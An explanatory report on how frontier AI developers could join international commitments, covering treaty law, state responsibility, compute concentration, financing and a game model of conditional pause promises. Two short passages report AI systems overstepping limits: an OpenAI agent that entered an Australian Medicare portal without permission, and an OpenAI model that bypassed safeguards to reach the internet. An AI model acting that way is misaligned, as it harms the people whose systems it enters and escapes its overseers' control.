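# Including AI companies in international commitments on frontier models

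## The kinds of international commitment and who can make them

An international commitment on frontier AI is a promise by a government or company to parties in more than one country about how it will develop, test, release or oversee the most capable AI models. Some of these promises are legally binding, but many are not. The difficulty is that states write most international law, while a few private companies build the technology.

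A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that it can handle many unrelated tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions. A frontier developer is a company or other organisation that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, and all three have their headquarters in the United States. The US is therefore their home state, meaning the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters. A company's home state usually has more power over it than any other state does.

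### From declaration to treaty

Commitments take five main forms, which the table lists from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Form | Who can sign | Who can complain of a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Usually governments; companies if the drafters invite them | Anyone, but not in court | Criticism, diplomatic pressure |
| Voluntary code | Usually companies | Other signatories, governments, the public | Criticism; expulsion, if the code allows it |
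| Code with legal effects | Companies | A regulator | Loss of the legal benefits of signing; action under the statute behind the code |
| Contract | Companies, states, international bodies | The other party to the contract | Damages or an order from a court or arbitrator |
| Treaty | States and international organisations | The other parties to the treaty | A duty under international law to stop the breach and repair the harm |

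The order reflects only legal force. A voluntary code with a precise testing threshold can require far more of a developer than a treaty that obliges its parties to cooperate.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a political declaration, so no signatory can sue another over it. In it, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI. A joint text is one that both governments and companies sign, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are a voluntary code. The companies promised, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards each model risk triggers.

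A code has legal effects when a statute backs it. Developers can decline to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act against signatories and non-signatories alike. Such commitments are quasi-binding because joining is voluntary but a breach has consequences, such as action by a regulator or loss of market access.

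Contracts and treaties are both binding, but under different legal systems. A company can make a contract with a state or an international body, and the contract is usually governed by some country's national law. According to the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, a state does not violate international law merely by breaking such a contract. Something more has to happen, such as the state's courts denying the company a fair hearing.

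### Why companies do not sign treaties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules on making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that states that never joined the convention may still have to follow it, because it largely wrote down existing custom. A separate 1986 convention covers treaties between states and international organisations. Neither convention covers an agreement that a company signs as a party.

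This follows from an older view of international law. Slawotsky's *Corporate liability for violating international law under The Alien Tort Statute* describes this classical view, in which international law consisted of dealings between sovereign nations and only states held rights and duties under it. Lawyers call the holder of such rights and duties a "subject" of international law, and the capacity to hold them international legal personality.

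In 1949, the International Court of Justice departed, at least partly, from the classical view. A UN mediator had died in an attack in Jerusalem, and the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state. The court observed that the UN could already conclude some treaties, enjoyed privileges and immunities, and existed separately from its members. It inferred that the UN was an international legal person and could therefore bring the claim. The court added that this did not make the UN a state.

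Alvarez (2011), in *Are Corporations “Subjects” of International Law?*, calls this reasoning circular. The court treated the UN as a person because it acted like one, then let it do more because it was a person. The same reasoning could be applied to companies, but scholars disagree about whether it should be.

James Crawford and Christopher Greenwood, two international lawyers, argued against it as expert witnesses in an American lawsuit over the alleged complicity of Talisman Energy, an oil company, in atrocities in Sudan. Outside one line of US cases, they said, courts had generally not found corporations liable under international law, so corporations were not its subjects. The trial judge rejected the argument in 2003, although the plaintiffs later lost for lack of proof. (US law has since moved some way back: in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* in 2018 the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot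 sue foreign corporations under the statute at issue.)

Andrew Clapham, another scholar whom Alvarez discusses, disagrees. The *Sunday Times*, a newspaper, can enforce rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Clapham reasons that if it has enough legal personality to hold rights, it may well have enough to bear duties. Rosalyn Higgins would drop this vocabulary and speak of "participants" in international law, which include states, companies and individuals.

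Alvarez sides mostly with Higgins. He accepts that companies already have some international rights and responsibilities, but he objects to deducing further ones from a label. Human rights advocates want companies to be legal persons so that courts can hold them to account, but a judge who takes the word literally may also give them a person's rights. He cites *Citizens United* as a warning. In that 2010 decision, the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending, partly on the ground that corporations are associations of people. Advocates who want AI developers to count as subjects of international law, in order to bind them, similarly risk strengthening the developers' legal position against regulators.

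Investment treaties give companies their fullest international rights. Alvarez counts nearly 3,000 bilateral investment treaties and trade agreements with investment chapters. In these agreements, states promise foreign investors fair and equitable treatment, and compensation for expropriation. Most modern ones also let investors bring their own claims before an international arbitral tribunal. If the state loses, it has a treaty obligation to pay, and the investor can ask local courts to enforce the award.

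Under the older system, diplomatic espousal, an injured company had to persuade its home state to take up the claim. The state could refuse, or settle for a fraction of the loss, and it had no duty to pass on any money it won. Under an investment treaty, the company itself decides whether to sue and what to argue. Many of these treaties also contain "umbrella clauses", which make a state's contractual promises to an investor treaty obligations as well. These clauses can give a contract international protection it would otherwise lack.

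Companies do not sign investment treaties but hold rights under them, so who signs an AI agreement is a separate question from who has rights and duties under it. If states can give companies international rights by treaty, they can presumably impose duties the same way. Alvarez points to counter-terrorism treaties that extend some obligations to corporations. Doubts about whether companies have international legal personality are therefore, on their own, a weak reason to think that international law cannot bind a developer directly.

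The better reasons for leaving treaties to states are legitimacy and enforcement. Alvarez argues that states remain the most legitimate makers of international law and its main enforcers. People usually regard even an undemocratic government as a more legitimate representative of its citizens than a corporate official, and a company's principal mandate under mainstream US corporate law is to pursue profit for its shareholders.

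### When a state answers for a company

If only states sign, much depends on when a state is responsible for what a company does. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the main statement of the rules. The UN General Assembly took note of these articles in December 2001 but has put off deciding whether to turn them into a convention. They still carry weight. *State Responsibility*, a chapter in the textbook *International Law: Doctrine, Practice, and Theory*, describes them as a useful and reliable restatement of customary law.

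By default, international law does not treat private conduct as the state's conduct. The International Law Commission explained that this limits a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state does not answer for every person or company with its nationality, so a developer's decision to release a model is not an act of the United States merely because the developer is incorporated in California.

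There are exceptions. The ones most likely to matter for AI companies cover:

- a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority;
- a company that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- conduct that the state afterwards adopts as its own.

A developer that ran a cyber operation on a government's orders would fall under the instructions exception. A developer that trained a commercial model for its own customers would normally not fall under any of the exceptions, even if the government was also a customer. There are no other exceptions unless a state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee that goes further.

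A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Commission's example, where private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is responsible for any failure to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it, but not for the seizure itself. More generally, states have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other states.

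The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. A private company, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company, ran a large zinc and lead smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the border. Sulphur dioxide from the plant drifted south into Washington State and, according to the UN Environment Programme, damaged trees, crops and soil there. The US government complained to the Canadian government. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments sent the remaining questions to a three-member tribunal.

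*Trail smelter case* (1941), in the UN's *Reports of International Arbitral Awards*, contains the tribunal's decisions of 1938 and 1941. The tribunal found that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. On that basis, the tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and said that the Canadian government had a duty to ensure the plant complied.

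The tribunal then dealt with the plant's operations in some detail. After scientists had spent several growing seasons studying how weather carried the fumes, it imposed a permanent regime of control on the smelter. The company was not a party to the arbitration. The two governments had promised each other to do whatever was needed to carry out the decision, so Canada had to make the company obey.

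Lawyers often cite the *Trail Smelter* case for more than it supports. Canada had agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention" international responsibility for the damage, although it added that the duty to control the smelter existed apart from the convention. Nobody could show the tribunal an earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied heavily on US Supreme Court judgments in disputes between American states. It also described Canada as responsible for the smelter's conduct, whereas under the International Law Commission's later scheme Canada would be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm. The modern version of the duty owes more to later cases such as *Pulp Mills* (2010), in which the International Court of Justice said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant environmental damage to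 another state.

Extending the duty to AI requires an imperfect analogy. The sulphur dioxide came from one smelter, fell on land that experts could inspect, and did its damage season after season, so the tribunal could study the harm and adjust the controls. A model's harms may pass through many users in many countries before anyone notices them, which makes clear and convincing evidence much harder to gather. For the gravest risks, a remedy that begins after the first serious injury may also come too late.

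### Is it enough to bind states?

Trail Smelter is nonetheless a good model of how obligations on states can control a company's conduct. Two governments settled what the company had to do, and its home state could make it comply. On this view, a frontier developer's signature adds little, because a state that has joined a treaty can legislate for every developer on its territory, including those that would never have volunteered.

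But the arrangement depends on the home state. Canada was willing to arbitrate and able to supervise one smelter. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset may refuse to join a treaty, and so not be bound by it, or may join and enforce it weakly. Regulators may also depend on the developers for most of what they know about a new model. These are reasons to want promises from the companies themselves, though these are usually weaker in law than a treaty. The dispute is over whether binding states is enough or whether the companies must promise too.

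## Why a few private companies build frontier models

If governments trained frontier models themselves, a treaty between states would cover the developers automatically, and company promises would hardly matter. This was plausible until recently, because public institutions owned the largest AI supercomputers, the sites where thousands of specialised chips work together to train large models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of these machines. In its snapshots for each June from 2019 to 2023, the most powerful machine always belonged to a public institution, usually Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. By March 2025, the most powerful was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

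Companies' share of the computing power in this dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may be larger. According to newer figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

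### The cost of entry

A frontier model is expensive before anyone uses it. The developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through computer chips, often for months, and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The amount of calculation, or compute, used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading supercomputers became about 2.5 times as powerful each year. They attribute this about equally to more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and faster ones (1.6 times as fast). Longer training runs account for some of the remaining growth in compute.

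Costs rose even as chips got faster. The hardware cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, from about $200 million for Oak Ridge's Summit in 2019 to an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. If that trend continued, the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for its data centre. It would need nine gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that a single site could easily obtain that much. Their cost estimates for individual machines could be wrong by a factor of three, but even then Colossus would have cost billions.

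Besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for earlier experiments, many of which lead nowhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

These costs are fixed: they stay the same however many customers the model attracts. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop. A company with a billion users needs to recover $10 from each of them, while a rival with 50 million users needs $200 from each for an equally good model. Scale therefore gives the largest developers an advantage that a small entrant cannot easily copy. It does not lower every cost, because the computing needed to answer users' requests grows with use. Answering requests took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

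### How revenue and investment pay for the next model

Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment buys better computers, which train more capable models, which attract more users and further investment. Anthropic's accounts, which became public when it prepared to sell shares in 2026, illustrate this cycle. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and it spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while computing and infrastructure costs had only quadrupled.

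Revenue has still not covered all of Anthropic's costs, and by June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts its cash at about 80% of that sum. Its largest bills are still to come. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, although only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. The listing and an accompanying private share sale raised another $107.3 billion.

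So far, revenue has mattered at least as much for persuading investors as for paying bills. A public laboratory with no product to sell cannot raise money this way. The cycle could also reverse, with falling revenue discouraging investment. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports the company's warning that many of its largest clients could cut or stop their spending.

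### Data centres, chips and staff

A developer without data centres has to rent them, and few companies have enough to rent out. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Chips in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
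| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals overlap too much to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing. The two leading developers without a large technology company as a parent depend on such companies for nearly all of theirs.

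The cloud companies that supply frontier developers also own shares in them and, in some cases, compete with them. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. At the price of the November listing, each of their stakes was worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the non-profit foundation that controls the company, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. These suppliers have power because the developers need their machines, but owning shares does not give them formal control. Anthropic's strategic partners have minimal voting rights, and its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

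The contracts may also make it harder for a developer to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on contracts with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic paused training because a model looked dangerous, it would still have to pay for the chips. It could use some of them to serve customers, but a promise to pause is more expensive to keep when the company has already committed to pay for the computing.

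Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Nvidia produces most of the world's AI chips, and every large developer wants them. Google partly avoids this competition by designing its own chips, which Epoch AI found gave it the most AI computing power of any owner at the end of 2025. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* describes further shortages of memory chips, electric power and land for data centres. Companies that can commit money years ahead can secure supplies more easily than a newcomer or a ministry with an annual budget.

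There is less evidence on staff. Pilz and colleagues, citing earlier work on training costs, say that research staff account for a substantial and growing part of the cost of AI development. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and thezvi reports that its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. A company with that income can offer researchers salaries and access to chips that few universities or government departments could match.

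### Public budgets beside private ones

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) about $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta about $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The total is about $745 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

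Only part of this $745 billion pays for frontier models. Alphabet expects to spend around 60% of its total on servers (S&P Global, 2026), and those servers also run its search engine and its cloud customers' software. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It would therefore be wrong to compare the whole amount with what governments spend on AI research.

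Public funding is still far below company spending. Amazon plans to spend an average of more than $4 billion a week in 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, large computing centres that companies and researchers would share. The British government has promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. In the United States, the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give academics access to computing, asked for $2.6 billion over six years. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that people often propose as a model for an international AI project, has an annual budget of between one and two billion Swiss francs.

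Rich governments could afford more than this, but they would struggle to keep up with rising costs. If the cost of the leading machine's hardware keeps multiplying by 1.9 each year, a budget that would buy that machine today will cover about a thirteenth of the leading machine's cost in four years. States fund CERN through fairly steady contributions over decades. That suits a particle accelerator, which stays useful for a long time, much better than a computer that rivals overtake within a year or two.

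### One company under many countries' laws

The leading developers are mostly American, but their investors, staff, suppliers and customers are not. Anthropic shows how many legal systems can apply to one company. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It trades on the Nasdaq, so US securities law governs what it tells investors. The US government can also restrict its models directly, as it did with an export control. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington to oppose that control.

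Other countries have less power over Anthropic than the United States does. According to its prospectus, Anthropic planned to offer its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe, which have their own rules for protecting investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company was hiring in Dublin, London and Zurich and planned an office in Tokyo. Local employment law covers those staff, and an office gives regulators someone in the country to question or fine. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from Nscale, a British cloud company.

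The location of a company's customers probably matters most in determining which governments can regulate it. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in 2025. Those users' countries can apply their own data protection and consumer law to the service, and the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer trained them.

These links give foreign governments power over what Anthropic does in their territory, but much less over what it does elsewhere. A country where Anthropic has many customers can fine the company or bar it from the market, but it cannot easily inspect a training run in an American data centre, let alone stop one. The location of the machines therefore adds to the home state's advantage. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data, and China had 15%.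 Customers abroad can rent machines through the cloud, so location doesn't always show who uses them, but it determines which government can send inspectors or cut off the electricity.

### Will the concentration last?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. This spreads the ability to use a model but not the ability to train its successor, though people often cite open-weight models as a reason to think that frontier development will not stay with a few companies. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have trained most of the leading open-weight models, so an international commitment about training would still concern a short list of developers. Once the weights were public, a commitment about who may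 use a model, or about keeping its safeguards in place, would have to reach far more people.

States could also build up their own developers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both investing in AI infrastructure, and a research institute backed by Abu Dhabi's government trains the Falcon models. Pilz and colleagues reviewed such projects in 2025 and found that most were small compared with the leading American machines. They also noted that the United States could block chip supplies to any project that threatened its lead. A state-backed developer in the Gulf may therefore still depend on the American government, even if it is independent of American AI companies.

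China has a stronger base, with large technology companies and its own chip industry. Many of its leading developers are private, but the state has more influence over them than the US government usually has over American developers. For example, they must register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. US export rules have made large AI supercomputers more expensive to build in China, though LaC News24 notes that the rules do not stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Chinese competition reduces the American share of frontier development, but the field remains almost as concentrated because a handful of large companies lead in China too.

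The financing looks more fragile. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, the credit rating agency Moody's has warned that this level of investment could weaken the credit of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. If investors became less willing to fund AI, spending would slow and the cost of competing at the frontier might rise more slowly. Developers that depend on outside money would probably suffer first, while Google and Meta can pay for much of their research from advertising. A downturn could therefore leave even fewer companies at the frontier.

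### Governments that buy shares

Some governments have responded to this concentration by investing in a developer. On 29 October 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, announced that his government would invest up to C$1.6 billion (about €1 billion) in Cohere, an AI company in Toronto. He said that a small number of companies in a small number of countries controlled the most powerful models, and that this put national sovereignty at risk. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) gives Cohere's valuation as C$35.7 billion, so the government would own at most about 4.5% if it invested the full amount at that valuation.

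The investment will not change which companies lead, because Cohere hoped to raise C$7 billion in total, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised the following month. It is also unclear whether Cohere is a frontier developer. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says it is one of very few companies building frontier AI at a global scale, but six months earlier BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* described Cohere as preferring smaller, custom models for businesses to large frontier ones.

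Cohere also has foreign ties, despite the talk of sovereignty. Schwarz Group, a German retail company, leads the funding round. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* lists Nvidia and a fund owned by Saudi Aramco among the other investors. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, needed the German government's approval.

The terms matter more for international commitments than the size of the stake. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report to it regularly. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, the company has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. A government that can withhold the next payment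 can influence a developer without passing a new law, and it could use the same method to secure promises about safety. Most of Cohere's promises concern jobs and investment, and none of those that Global News lists sets a level of risk at which Cohere must stop training a model or keep it from the public. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some industry experts have questioned the deal's opaque terms.

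The government is responsible for protecting the public from dangerous AI, and it now also gains if Cohere grows. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, combined both roles when he said that the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". The government invests through a state-owned investment corporation, which partly separates the investment from the regulators. The 4.5% stake is also small relative to the national budget, so the direct financial incentive to favor the company is modest.

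The political temptation is probably greater. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wants the state to help build global champions. He counts Cohere among them, so he may be reluctant to delay its next model. If Canada negotiates international limits on frontier models, it will be part-owner of a company that those limits might cover. It could reduce this conflict of interest by giving safety decisions to a body that has no say in the investment.

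## The case for companies signing alongside governments

The country where an AI developer is based can bind it by law, but other countries have to hope that it does. One response is to ask developers to sign international agreements themselves, alongside governments.

The best-known case for companies signing alongside governments is *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They argued that technology companies hold real and sometimes exclusive power over the digital spaces they build, so rules made without them will fail. They wanted companies to take part in international summits and be "signatories to any agreements on AI", but not to have the same rights as states, because companies do not act for citizens as states do.

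Signing was part of a larger plan that also included a scientific panel like the one on climate change, arms-control talks between the United States and China, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond to AI crises, modelled on the body that monitors global finance. The plan was meant to include every country and company because dangerous software is easy to copy, and a single uncooperative one could undo the restraint of all the others. It therefore had to be easy to join, with serious consequences for leaving.

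Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection when the essay appeared, so he was proposing a seat for companies like his own. He now heads Microsoft's AI division, and he does not treat signatures as a substitute for law. He told Axios in November 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Bremmer's *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) describes the power of American technology companies and the American government as increasingly fused. If he is right, foreign governments may gain little from a developer's signature unless the White House supports it.

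### Earlier joint texts on cybersecurity

The idea is older than frontier AI. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, in which governments would promise to protect civilians from cyberattacks in peacetime, as the Geneva Conventions protect them in war. States would not attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. They would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them, and an independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. Smith argued that companies needed a role because they own much of the infrastructure that attackers use and are usually the first to respond.

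Under Microsoft president Brad Smith's 2017 proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention, only governments would have joined the convention. Companies would have made a parallel agreement to defend their customers everywhere and not to help any government attack them. More than 30 companies signed such an agreement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in April 2018. Governments have never negotiated the convention.

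French president Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, and about 50 states and well over 100 companies backed its nine principles. These included protecting elections from interference and stopping companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. The United States did not join until 2021, which shows that a joint text can gain a major power's support after its launch. But the Paris Call has no enforcement body, and it is hard to name an attack that it prevented.

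Supporters of joint texts on AI tend to run several arguments together, although each rests on a different assumption.

### What the companies know and control

Developers know more about their models than any government does. They hold the weights, the test results and the records of what their AI agents did, and they can stop a training run within minutes. The argument for having them sign is that a commitment made only by governments would depend on companies that have not agreed to it.

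The argument works only if governments cannot get the same knowledge and control by law, and often they can. Drug companies know more about their drugs than regulators do, but regulators require them to hand over trial data without asking them to sign a treaty. Governments can also force companies to take models offline. SecurityWeek reported that a US government directive in June 2026 forced Anthropic to do this with its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the company thought the step unwarranted.

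Expertise is a better reason to consult a company than to have it sign. Governments have heard from AI companies without making them parties to anything. In June 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at a working lunch with G7 leaders. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The council can invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and such guests have no vote.

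The argument is stronger for information that regulators would not think to request. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but Ya Libnan reports that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. No government could have demanded that specific finding. A law could require developers to report any dangerous discovery, but until countries pass such laws, a company's promise to disclose such discoveries is useful.

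### Treaties are slow

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took 11 years to come into force. At that pace, developers would have retired today's models long before a treaty on them took effect. A joint political text is much quicker. Less than five months passed between the G7 lunch of 17 June and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November.

But treaties can also be quick. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, states had adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents with effects across borders, and it came into force in October. They moved fast because the accident had frightened them and the duty was narrow. Slow treaties are usually slow because states disagree about what to require, and inviting companies does not remove that disagreement. Texts that governments and companies sign together may be quick mainly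 because they require so little.

Agreeing on a text quickly also matters less if it never leads to law. Supporters expect early promises to become law, as has happened in other fields, but almost ten years after Smith's speech, the cybersecurity promises have not become the convention he wanted.

### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

A third argument is that a company can act inside a country that has little power over it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, and a hearing followed on 6 October.

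It is hard to find a rule that required OpenAI to tell Australia about the agent's conduct, and international law put no such duty on the company. The United States was not responsible for that conduct either, because OpenAI was not acting on US instructions. The US government had its own duty of due diligence, and the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must warn others of a danger that it knows about on its territory. That would help Australia only if the US government knew of the danger. Even then, the *Trail Smelter* standard of serious injury and clear evidence would be hard to meet if the agent had entered the portal without doing much damage.

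Australian law is more useful, but it mostly covers the break-in rather than the failure to disclose it. The Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and it can apply when the effects occur in Australia. A prosecutor would have to show intent and knowledge, which is difficult if no person told the agent to enter. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. Here, that duty fell first on the Australian authorities, who did not know about the breach. It might have applied to OpenAI if the agent had copied patients' data and OpenAI had then held it.

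In the Seoul Commitments, OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to "work toward information sharing", with no deadline and no duty to warn a particular country. So OpenAI probably had a moral duty to warn Australia promptly after it found out, but it did not clearly have a duty under any rule that Australia could enforce.

A joint text could fill this gap with one sentence committing any developer whose system enters a foreign computer without permission to tell that country's government within a fixed number of days. Australia could also fill it alone, because OpenAI has customers there and an Australian law could make reporting a condition of serving them. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Australia had the power to impose such a rule on OpenAI but had not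 written one. The argument for company promises is stronger for a country whose market is too small to give it that power.

### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

One argument for including companies is that every company, like every country, is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, described this pressure in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

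OpenAI made the same complaint after it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. One of the models had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet without permission. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, which would let companies be careful without falling behind.

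A simple game shows why a rival's promise matters. Two equally strong developers, A and B, can each slow down for safety work or race ahead. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a company, taking both profit and danger into account.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

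If B slows down, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. A cannot fix this by promising to slow down whatever happens, because B would then race and get 5.

Now suppose each company can sign, and will always keep, a conditional promise: "I will slow down if you sign this too; otherwise I may race." If B has signed, A gets 4 by signing and only 2 by refusing, because its refusal frees B to race. If B has not signed, A gets 2 either way. Signing is therefore A's best choice, since it can raise A's payoff and never lowers it. The promise works because neither company can race while the other slows down.

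This assumes that companies keep the promise. If B cannot see what A is training, A can sign, race in secret and get 5 instead of 4. B can do the same, and if both race, they are back at 2 each.

Monitoring reduces what A can expect to gain by cheating. Let *p* be the chance that B catches A in time to start racing again. If A cheats, it gets 5 if B doesn't catch it in time and 2 if B does, for an average of 5 − 3*p*. A gets 4 by being honest, provided that B is honest too. A therefore gains nothing by cheating if *p* is at least one-third.

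If a company caught cheating also faces a penalty of *F*, the chance of detection needs to be only 1/(3 + *F*). A penalty of 2 lowers the threshold from one-third to one-fifth. If nobody can detect cheating, no penalty is large enough.

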